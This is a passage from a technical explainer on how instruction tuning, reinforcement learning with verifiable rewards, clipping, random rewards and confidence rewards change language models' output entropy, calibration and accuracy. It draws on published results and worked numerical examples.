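The result is weaker evidence that tuning does nothing more than this. The small model supplied words exactly where the base model was most uncertain, and replacing a varied choice with a confident model's word lowers the entropy at that position, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose a ten-token passage has two uncertain tokens with 4 bits of entropy each and eight others with 0.25 bits each. The total is 10 bits, or 1 bit per token on average, so the branching factor is 2. If a chat model always fills in the two uncertain tokens the same way, 2 bits remain and the branching factor falls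 to about 1.15, even if the base model is as uncertain as before about the other eight.

The supplied words may also have conveyed more than style. A word chosen at an uncertain point can settle the topic or structure of an answer, in which case almost any sensible word would narrow what follows. Having a second base model supply the words would help separate the effect of a chat model's style from the effect of making any choice at that point.

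Most importantly, two policies can have the same branching factor and write completely different things, like "always A" and "always D" in the first section. So to show that tuning only chooses openings, researchers would have to compare the tuned model's probabilities with the base model's throughout the reply. KL divergence adds up token by token, and in that case nearly all of it should come from the first few tokens. For example, if the base model uses a certain opening 1% of the time and the tuned model always uses it, the opening contributes 6.6 bits and the rest of the reply should contribute almost nothing.

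An earlier result counts against the strongest version of the claim. One of Janus's random-number prompts in *Mysteries of mode collapse* already included the start of the answer, "Ok, the integer is", and the base model still spread its probability over many numbers. The assistant-like opening did not make the base model's distribution as narrow as text-davinci-002's, so tuning had also changed the probabilities after the opening.

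The steering explanation may still be right for much of ordinary chat, where many replies follow familiar patterns. If so, a chat model can have far lower entropy than its base model and still be fairly close to it, because the two differ mainly in how they begin their replies.

### Calibration and semantic entropy

When a model always gives the same answer, its confidence may be justified or excessive, and the entropy is the same in both cases. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, helps to distinguish them. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

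For a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of a single letter. For free-form answers, researchers can use semantic entropy, which they calculate by sampling several replies, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten replies give Canberra as Australia's capital and two give Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however differently the eight are worded. Farquhar and colleagues used this measure in 2024 to detect hallucinations, reasoning that invented answers tend to change from one sample to the next. The method can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the semantic entropy is zero if all ten replies give Sydney.

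Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, checked whether this kind of confidence matches accuracy. They sampled answers to each question repeatedly at temperature 1 and used another language model to reduce each one to a short answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model answered in a single word, in a full sentence or after writing out its reasoning.

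Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of these three styles. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks base models' calibration. OpenAI had already reported a loss of calibration in its 2023 GPT-4 report.

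Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by the training objective. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If each answer is treated as simply right or wrong, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average surprisal from about 1.004 to 0.971 bits. Training on prediction should find such improvements when they are easy to learn. To lower its confidence correctly, the model needs some internal estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to give a certain answer. That is plausible for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet, which would explain why base models lose their calibration there. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full and support the others with weaker theorems and experiments.

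Rewarding correct answers creates a different incentive. In Christiano's example, "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of questions. Saying "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time is right on 68% of them, while always saying "yes" is right on 80%. If each correct answer earns a point, training will favour always saying "yes", although the model's sampled answers will then look certain and be wrong one time in five. The same incentive applies in RLVR, where researchers have measured miscalibration during training on mathematics.

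Calibration can therefore distinguish between models with similarly low entropy. Suppose two models are each sampled repeatedly on 1,000 questions, and each gives its most common answer to a question in 95% of samples. One model's most common answer is right on 950 questions and the other's on 750. The first model's low entropy is consistent with its accuracy. The second model gives alternative answers too rarely for its accuracy, so something other than training for accurate prediction has probably narrowed its output.

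Overconfidence need not come from training on a reward. At temperature zero, a calibrated base model always gives its most likely answer, so it appears 100% confident even though that answer is right no more often than before. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always sound certain could have a similar effect. A fair test has to sample at temperature 1, and even then it shows only that the model is overconfident, not why.

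Sampling can also make a model look overconfident even when its replies express uncertainty. If a model always replies "probably Canberra", a procedure that reduces each reply to a short answer will drop the "probably", record "Canberra" every time and put the model's confidence at 100%. Calibration can only be measured on questions with correct answers, so it can't show whether a model that always suggests the same food or the same story has become too narrow.

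Low token entropy doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. Yang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models, and that their accuracy varied less between repeated samples. Anthropic sorted the errors of several 2025 reasoning models into consistent and inconsistent ones, and found that longer reasoning came with more inconsistent errors. The two findings are compatible because a model has many chances to make a slightly different choice during a long chain of reasoning. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 1,000-token chain has about 263 bits of entropy, enough for two attempts at the same problem to reach different answers.

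## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: entropy traded for accuracy

The best evidence that entropy tracks optimization comes from RLVR on mathematics. An automatic checker rewards correct final answers, so accuracy on new problems measures fairly directly how well training has selected for the intended outcome. Researchers can also record entropy and accuracy throughout a training run and check whether one predicts the other.

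### An equation linking entropy to accuracy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and programming problems. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the training used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In every run, the average token entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero, while test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, these shares had risen to 94% and 93%.

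A simple equation described the relationship:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Here R is test accuracy, H is entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, for example, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 44% at 0.25 nats and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the equation implies that accuracy can't exceed b − a, which is 50% in this example. Cui and colleagues describe training as a trade of entropy for reward that ends when the entropy runs out.

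The equation could also forecast accuracy. The researchers fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For final accuracy, the typical error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

A good fit within one run is weaker evidence than it looks. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, and plotting any two such quantities against each other gives points near a smooth curve. The number of training steps would also predict accuracy in a single run. The exponential form adds little at low entropies, since between 0 and 0.25 nats it differs from a straight line by at most about 3% of the total change in accuracy.

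Two other results are harder to explain as a side effect of time. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different reinforcement learning algorithms, all three runs followed the same curve. The curve's constants also changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, so the researchers could estimate a large model's constants from those of smaller models.

Cui and colleagues don't present the equation as universal. They note that other researchers observed different entropy patterns when starting from different models or training on replies the model had not written. In their own experiments, changing the training data changed the equation's constants.

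### Why rewarding correct answers usually lowers entropy

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of replies, often eight, and a checker scores them. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight replies are correct, each correct reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens in replies with positive advantages more likely and those in replies with negative advantages less likely.

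As the first section explained, reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Cui and colleagues derive an approximation of this effect for one small update:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

In this formula, η is the size of the update, π(a) is the probability of action a, and A(a) is its advantage. When likely actions tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. This version applies to natural policy gradient, an idealized algorithm. For ordinary policy gradient, π(a)A(a) replaces A(a), which gives likely actions more influence.

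Suppose a policy solves a problem by a common method 90% of the time and by a rare method 10% of the time. Its entropy is 0.47 bits. If only the common method gives the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 point, the policy averages 0.9 points. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the common method has an advantage of 0.1 and the rare one has an advantage of −0.9. The covariance between log-probability (base 2) and advantage is 0.285, which is positive, so entropy falls. An update that raises the common method's probability to 95% lowers entropy to 0.29 bits.

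If only the rare method gives the right answer, the covariance is −0.285 and entropy rises. An update that raises the rare method's probability to 20% increases entropy to 0.72 bits. With further training, entropy peaks at 1 bit when the two methods are equally likely, then falls back to 0.29 bits by the time the rare method reaches 95%.

Training has therefore produced the same entropy in both cases, but the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.02 bits in the first and 2.88 bits in the second, where the policy had to reverse its preference. The entropy does not reflect this roughly 120-fold difference.

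In practice, entropy mostly falls because base models already tend to give correct answers more probability than wrong ones. When Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed positive and tracked how fast entropy fell. It was larger for easy problems, where the model already reliably favored correct answers, than for hard ones. Petrenko and colleagues likewise predict that entropy will fall when the starting model already favors the answers that are rewarded. A rapid fall in entropy can therefore be a sign that training is reinforcing what the model already did, which requires little movement away from the reference policy.

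*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes how the process can also become a feedback loop. Reinforcing successful replies narrows the distribution, a narrower model finds fewer new ways to succeed, and further training reinforces an even smaller set of replies.

GRPO also stops learning from a problem when all the replies in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, eight independent replies all earn the same reward less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 95%, they do so 66% of the time. This helps explain why accuracy levels off as entropy approaches zero.

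The covariance formula explains the overall direction of entropy better than it explains changes at individual tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula's estimates with measured changes in token entropy in three models. The correlation never exceeded 0.05, while the paper's own formula, which also uses the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the covariance formula omits higher-order effects and clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change a probability.

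Hao and colleagues also show that penalizing an unlikely wrong token concentrates the distribution further, while penalizing a likely wrong token spreads probability to the alternatives. Training on an outcome can therefore raise entropy without reinforcing anything rare, if it mostly corrects confident mistakes.

### Accuracy gains without an entropy loss

If models had to lose entropy to become more accurate, holding entropy steady should stop them from improving. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They first measured the model's entropy on 1,000 of the problems. During training, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that starting level, and strengthened the bonus for as long as entropy stayed too low. Entropy dropped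 at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level, whereas with plain GRPO it fell close to zero.

Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The untrained model solved 10.0% of the problems on average over 64 attempts. Plain GRPO raised this to 31.4%, and GRPO with the entropy bonus to 34.0%.

This difference is too small to show that preserving entropy produces a better model. It is less than one problem out of 30, and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was nearly equal, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the model with the bonus averaged 18.0%, against 21.1% for the model without it. But average mathematics accuracy more than doubled from 20.4% in both runs, so large gains don't require a large loss of entropy.

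Jin and colleagues also trained the same model in many other ways. Some of their results show how loosely entropy and accuracy are connected:

| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Plain GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 7.9% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 6.3% |
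| No penalties for below-average replies | 0.015 | 42.3% | 10.9% |
| No reinforcement of above-average replies | 0.884 | 42.7% | 3.6% |

The last two rows differ in entropy by a factor of 60 but in mathematics accuracy by less than half a point. Training that only penalized below-average replies doubled the model's accuracy while more than doubling its entropy. Reward clearly shaped this policy, but an observer who judged optimization by low entropy would conclude that it had hardly been optimized.

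Within a single run by Cui and colleagues, lower entropy goes with higher accuracy, so the rank correlation between the two should be close to −1. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy depended on the benchmark. It was 0.42 on AIME 2024, close to zero on AIME 2025 and another mathematics benchmark, and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench. It was highest, at 0.63, on a test of following instructions. They appear to have calculated these correlations across models trained in different ways, because the scores they list for their finished models give similar correlations.

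Only the programming result resembles the equation's prediction, although the training data contained no programming problems. The sign of the correlation can also depend on how researchers define success, since varied attempts are more useful when only one has to succeed. When Jin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct, the correlation with entropy was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks.

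The training data also affected entropy. Jin and colleagues made smaller training sets by random sampling and by picking clusters of similar problems. Models trained on fewer problems ended with lower entropy, and at equal size, the clustered sets usually led to lower entropy than the random ones. A model trained on a clustered set of 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so its lower entropy reflected narrower training data rather than better performance.

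Part of the fall in entropy came from the model becoming more confident in its wrong answers. Before training, the model generally gave correct replies a higher probability than incorrect ones. Training with GRPO made both kinds of reply more probable and narrowed the gap between them, which worsened the model's calibration. Calibration worsened more when Jin and colleagues deliberately pushed entropy down, and less when they used an entropy bonus.

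### Training that preserves entropy

Many researchers see the loss of entropy as a problem to fix, because a model that always tries the same approach can't discover a better one. Cui and colleagues tried rewarding entropy directly, but found a fixed bonus hard to tune. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy grow out of control, and an intermediate one kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

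A narrower intervention worked better. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens, so a few tokens had a very large influence on entropy. The KL-Cov method applies a penalty only to tokens like these. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. Once entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high.

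Using the same base model and training data, Cui and colleagues changed the update rule and got both higher entropy and higher accuracy. The ceiling their equation predicts therefore applies to only one way of training the model. They also report no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level they chose through such interventions.

Other, later methods control entropy by reweighting tokens. Hao and colleagues reduce the weight of any token whose update would sharply raise or lower entropy. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% accuracy with this method, compared with 44.2% with plain GRPO. *STARE* (2026) adjusts the weights of selected tokens to keep entropy near a target. It outperformed competing methods by 4% to 8% on AIME 2024 and 2025, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

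Petrenko and colleagues reduce the advantage of tokens that are already likely, and automatically adjust the size of this reduction to keep entropy near its starting level. Test scores were linked more closely to entropy over the course of training than to entropy at the end. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps ended with similar accuracy. The link was stronger for tasks with software tools than for AIME. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained the starting models heavily for AIME-style problems, leaving little to explore.

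Petrenko and colleagues trained models on either mathematics or tool use and then switched them to the other task. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models that had kept theirs continued to explore and improve. Low entropy may therefore be a better indicator of how much a model can still learn from reward than of how much it has already learned.

The reported gains from these methods vary between groups. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same six benchmarks, Hao and colleagues measured 44.4% for KL-Cov and 44.2% for plain GRPO, while Xu and colleagues measured 50.5% and 45.5%. Their training and testing settings differed, so a gain of a few points may not carry over to another setup.

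More entropy isn't always useful, either. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) adjusted the treatment of correct and incorrect replies separately. Adjusting only the treatment of incorrect replies left entropy lower than the standard algorithm did without harming reasoning, so the lost entropy had not been contributing to accuracy. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measures entropy only over outputs that a checker has validated, so varied wrong answers don't count.

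*RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies models that act over several steps, separates two kinds of variety with an identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

X is the problem and Z is the model's reasoning. H(Z|X), the output entropy discussed so far, is how much the reasoning varies when the problem stays the same. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning depends on the problem. A model that picks at random from eight stock lines of reasoning, whatever the problem is, has 3 bits of output entropy and no mutual information. If a second model always picks the line that suits the problem, and each line suits an eighth of the problems, it has no output entropy and 3 bits of mutual information. The first model would look better if judged by output entropy alone, but only the second is responding to the problems. In *RAGEN-2*'s experiments, mutual information correlated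 with performance much more strongly than entropy did.

Some methods now treat falling entropy as a warning only in certain circumstances. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, treats a fall in entropy as normal when a model is becoming confident in useful behaviour. It identifies a collapse only when entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped rising, then reverts to an earlier checkpoint and adds an entropy bonus. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates entropy separately for each prompt, because a policy's entropy can vary widely between tasks.

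### A separate curve for each training recipe

Entropy falls in many training setups, but runs with similar entropy can differ in accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a consistent decline in entropy across batch sizes, model sizes, reply lengths and numbers of tasks. It also compares two runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Their entropy followed nearly identical paths, yet the run with larger batches was much more accurate at every stage. The paper cites this result as evidence against Cui and colleagues' proposal that entropy predicts performance.

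Xu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two versions of GRPO. The standard version makes eight updates from each batch of replies, so the later updates rely on replies from a slightly outdated model. The other collects new replies after each update. Entropy fell to nearly zero in both, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.5% for the standard version and 50.1% for the other. A third version, which balanced the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, kept entropy stable and reached 52.4%.

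Entropy may track reward on the training problems better than it tracks accuracy on new ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the two runs with the lowest entropy had the highest training reward but were not the most accurate on the benchmarks. Jin and colleagues found that making more updates from each batch lowered entropy faster and raised training reward, but improved average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by less than one point. The link with training reward is better evidence that entropy measures optimization pressure, because the algorithm directly optimizes that reward. But the runs being compared must be similar, since an entropy bonus or a different set of training problems can change entropy by itself.

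The model's entropy before reinforcement learning also matters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measured it after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Entropy was 0.227 nats after one pass through the examples and 0.120 nats after 5.8 passes, so the additional fine-tuning alone had removed almost half of it. GRPO then widened the difference between the two models.

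Cui and colleagues' equation therefore holds within a single training recipe, meaning a particular base model, set of training problems and way of updating the model. Researchers can fit a and b to the early part of a run and forecast the rest, but they can't infer a and b from a finished model's entropy alone. At an entropy of 0.1 nats, the equation gives an accuracy of 48% if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, but 26% if a is 0.4 and b is the same.

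## Training with no outcome signal: random rewards and rewards for confidence

In RLVR, entropy usually falls while accuracy rises. Random rewards provide a control experiment to test whether selection for correct answers is needed for the fall. Researchers keep the model, the problems and the algorithm but replace the answer checker with a coin toss, so a reply earns 1 point or 0 regardless of its content, and training favours no outcome. If entropy still falls, something other than an outcome signal must be lowering it.

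When a coin toss sets the reward, the covariance between a reply's probability and its advantage is zero on average. As Chen and colleagues point out, the covariance formula for entropy therefore predicts no change. Entropy often falls anyway, mainly because of clipping, a rule that limits how far training moves the model between batches of replies.

### How clipping favours likely tokens

Because PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from each batch of replies, they track a ratio for each token:

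r = π_new(token) / π_old(token).

π_old is the policy that wrote the reply, and π_new is the current one. If the token's advantage is A, it contributes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A)

to the quantity that training maximizes. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Researchers commonly set both ε values to 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. Training then stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. The first update from a batch can't trigger either limit, because every ratio starts at 1.

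The limits restrict how far a token's probability can move in each batch, but they don't restrict how far it can drift from the base model over many batches. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth with every batch passes 90% after 25 batches.

These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 90% and ten others 1% each. The 90% token can never reach its upper limit, because 1.2 times 90% is 108%, but a 1% token reaches its limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore restricts only the unlikely tokens, and reinforcing those would have spread the distribution out. As a result, clipping upward updates makes entropy lower than it would be in the same training without clipping.

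The lower limit also acts mainly on unlikely tokens. Once penalties have pushed a 1% token down to 0.8%, clipping blocks further penalties on it in that batch, so less of its probability moves to the favourite. The favourite, at 90%, would have to fall to 72% before clipping blocked further penalties on it. Clipping downward updates therefore raises entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two effects in one formula. For random rewards and natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at a given position is approximately

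ΔH ≈ c [p(S_low − H) − q(S_high − H)].

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the size of the updates and rewards, p is the chance that a token sampled from the current policy is past the lower limit, and S_low is the average surprisal of such tokens. For the upper limit, q and S_high are defined the same way. In the example above, the entropy H is 0.80 bits and a 1% token has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. If all the tokens past the limits are unlikely, S_low and S_high are both greater than H, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

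This depends on one token dominating the distribution, which is usually true of trained language models. Park and colleagues measured it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using replies to grade-school math problems. One token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps of training. They also tried random rewards on a randomly initialized model, whose predictions were almost uniform. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats over the whole run, even with much tighter limits.

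### Entropy under random rewards

Park and colleagues tested small Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With symmetric limits and coin-toss rewards, entropy fell in all three model families. In the Qwen model, it also fell when rewards came from a biased coin or a normal distribution. A small KL penalty did not reverse the effect of either limit.

The formula gives the direction of each effect but not which one is larger, so the evidence for the overall fall comes from experiments. One likely reason for the fall is that a 20% rise is a smaller step on a logarithmic scale than a 20% fall, so tokens reach the upper limit sooner. Tokens past the upper limit also have higher current probabilities, which gives them more weight in the formula.

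Chen and colleagues got the same result with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its entropy fell under random rewards with clipping and rose without clipping. To explain the rise, they looked beyond the first-order approximation, in which random rewards cancel out. For a policy with two actions, they found that random rewards without clipping lower entropy on average when the more likely action has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it when that probability is higher.

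Random changes to a policy can lower its entropy, but they tend to raise it when the policy is already nearly deterministic, because it has little entropy left to lose. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and a coin toss either doubles or halves the odds of one over the other. If the actions start out equally likely, either result makes one of them a 2 to 1 favorite, and entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.92. If one action starts at 99%, its odds of 99 to 1 become either 198 to 1 or 49.5 to 1. Entropy is then either 0.046 or 0.140 bits, an average of 0.093, up from 0.081.

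The effect of random rewards can also depend on the training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts increase entropy and degrade a model's abilities, while on a narrow range they can lower entropy by reinforcing answers the model already gives often. The broad sets contained 10,000 prompts and the narrow ones 100, so the comparison doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. The finding still limits how far Park and colleagues' result extends, because their random-reward experiments all used grade-school mathematics.

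Entropy can fall without the policy moving far from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives its most likely token 90% probability at some position, raising that to 100% removes all the entropy at that position and adds only 0.15 bits of KL divergence.

### Separating the reward from the clipping rule

True rewards can also lower entropy by themselves. Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit but kept the lower one, so clipping could only raise entropy. Entropy rose under random rewards but fell under true rewards, so selection for correct answers must have lowered it by more than clipping raised it. They attribute the drop to the suppression of incorrect lines of reasoning.

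This is some of the best evidence that low entropy indicates optimization pressure, because entropy rose with random rewards and fell with true rewards. However, the run with random rewards used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the run with true rewards used one with 3 billion, so part of the difference could come from the model.

Jin and colleagues varied the limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true rewards. The table lists their settings from the highest entropy to the lowest:

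| Setting | Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 | 1.28 | Rose |
| Clip-Free | None | None | Fell, but less than in the settings below |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 | 1.20 | Fell less than with the default |
| Default | 0.80 | 1.20 | Fell close to zero |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 | 1.20 | Fell the most |

With the same model, problems and answer checker, raising the upper limit from 1.20 to 1.28 made entropy rise instead of fall. More updates on each batch make entropy fall faster under the default limits, but they made it rise faster under Clip-Higher.

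Clip-Free, which uses no clipping, comes closest to showing the effect of the reward alone. Its entropy fell, which supports Park and colleagues' view that true rewards can lower entropy. But the balance between the effects of reward and clipping differs between setups. Entropy rose when Jin and colleagues loosened the upper limit, and it fell when Park and colleagues removed that limit. Both groups found that a looser upper limit leaves entropy higher than the default does, and this relative effect is more dependable than whether entropy rises or falls overall.

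Park and colleagues also isolated the effect of clipping within a single update. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with true rewards, made four identical copies after one update, and gave each copy a second update from the same data. One copy had both clipping limits, one had neither, and the other two had one each. On average, the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Because the copies differed only in their limits, clipping caused these changes. The changes are small, but a training run contains many such updates.

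The limits also affected how many problems a model could solve in repeated attempts. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and true rewards, removing the upper limit raised pass@32, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, from 53.5% to 58.5%. Average accuracy over single attempts barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit instead reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%.

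These figures average only three runs per setting, and pass@32 typically varied between runs by about 3 to 5 points. The gain was also uneven, with pass@32 rising from 26.3% to 38.2% on AIME 2024 but falling from 88.3% to 85.7% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A separate test on a smaller model, with 15 combinations of limits, showed a similar overall pattern. Higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. A model's entropy may therefore be a better guide to the range of solutions it can find than to how often it is right.

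### Why random rewards sometimes raise accuracy

Random rewards attracted attention because they sometimes improve a model's accuracy. According to Chen and colleagues, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that coin-toss rewards produced large gains in Qwen's mathematics models but not in several other model families. Shao and colleagues suggested that the upper limit, by holding back unlikely tokens, amplifies what the model already tends to write, which could raise accuracy if the model is usually right.

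Park and colleagues propose a related explanation, that training with random rewards mainly reduces entropy and that the lower entropy then affects reasoning. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in their own experiments entropy fell in Llama and Olmo models as well as in Qwen, while Shao and colleagues found little or no benefit from random rewards for Llama and Olmo.

Chen and colleagues reject the explanation that clipping causes the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 often improved without clipping, while entropy rose, and sometimes declined with clipping. Without clipping, a Llama model already trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its updates became unstable around step 150 and accuracy dropped sharply. The Llama model also improved with clipping, so accuracy could rise at either higher or lower entropy.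 On harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

They also calculate that, with realistic settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This argument is weaker than the experiments because, under random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly noise that cancels out over time. A small but consistent bias can accumulate, as clipping's effect on entropy does.

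Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a random reward does less damage to a stronger model. If n of G replies to a problem are correct, true rewards would give the correct replies a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. With 16 replies, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They show that switching from true to random rewards loses exactly this amount on average, so a model with 14 correct replies loses less than one with 8.

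This helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve. When the loss equals the whole ideal signal, correct replies have no advantage on average. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct replies out of 16 has as small a loss as one with 14. Chen and colleagues partly address the symmetry by separating errors that reward wrong replies from errors that fail to reward correct ones. The first kind makes up a smaller share of the errors for strong models.

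In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of a model's replies is enough to explain the gains. They took two versions of an Olmo model, one from the end of main pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more selective data. They trained both on the same stored replies with the same random rewards. When the replies came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the replies came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7.

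Both versions earned chance rewards for the same number of wrong replies, so something about the model being trained must also matter. Mao and colleagues propose that random updates can strengthen abilities that a model has but does not yet use reliably. Because the problems were synthetic arithmetic, the gains probably did not come entirely from test answers the model had seen before.

In another experiment, the training prompts contained random tokens in place of a mathematics question. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the instruction was also removed, accuracy never went above 23%. Since neither kind of prompt contained a problem, the difference probably arose because the instruction led the model to write in a mathematical style, which the random updates could then reinforce.

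One run with shared replies took the later Olmo version from 13.5% to 80.0%, far above the average. But choosing the best of 16 runs by test score adds an outcome signal that the rewards did not contain, worth about 4 bits of selection. The average gains involve no such selection, and they show that a policy can improve at a task even when its reward does not favour correct answers.

### Rewarding low entropy directly

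Random rewards lower entropy only as a side effect, but some researchers train for low entropy directly. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded each reply with the negative of its average token entropy, which can be computed without knowing the correct answer. GRPO then increased the probability of the model's more confident replies.

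The researchers tested it on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, and compared it with two simple controls. One control rewarded replies only for putting the final answer in the required format, and the other used a coin toss. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Reward | Average accuracy on the five sets | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2% | 11.0% |
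| Correct format | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Confidence | 57.7% | 27.0% |

Random rewards and the format reward produced almost identical gains, so in this model random rewards may have done little more than make the answers easier for the grader to parse. Rewarding confidence produced a gain almost three times as large, but nearly half of its lead over the controls came from AIME, which has only 30 problems. On all but one benchmark, the researchers also trained the model on the test questions. The model never saw the answers, but these gains may not carry over fully to new questions.

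Training a model to favour its most common answer helps when that answer is usually right. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, always giving its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question to 100%. If it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same change lowers its accuracy to zero. Entropy over the answers falls to zero in both cases. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong and that such errors could make their method fail catastrophically.

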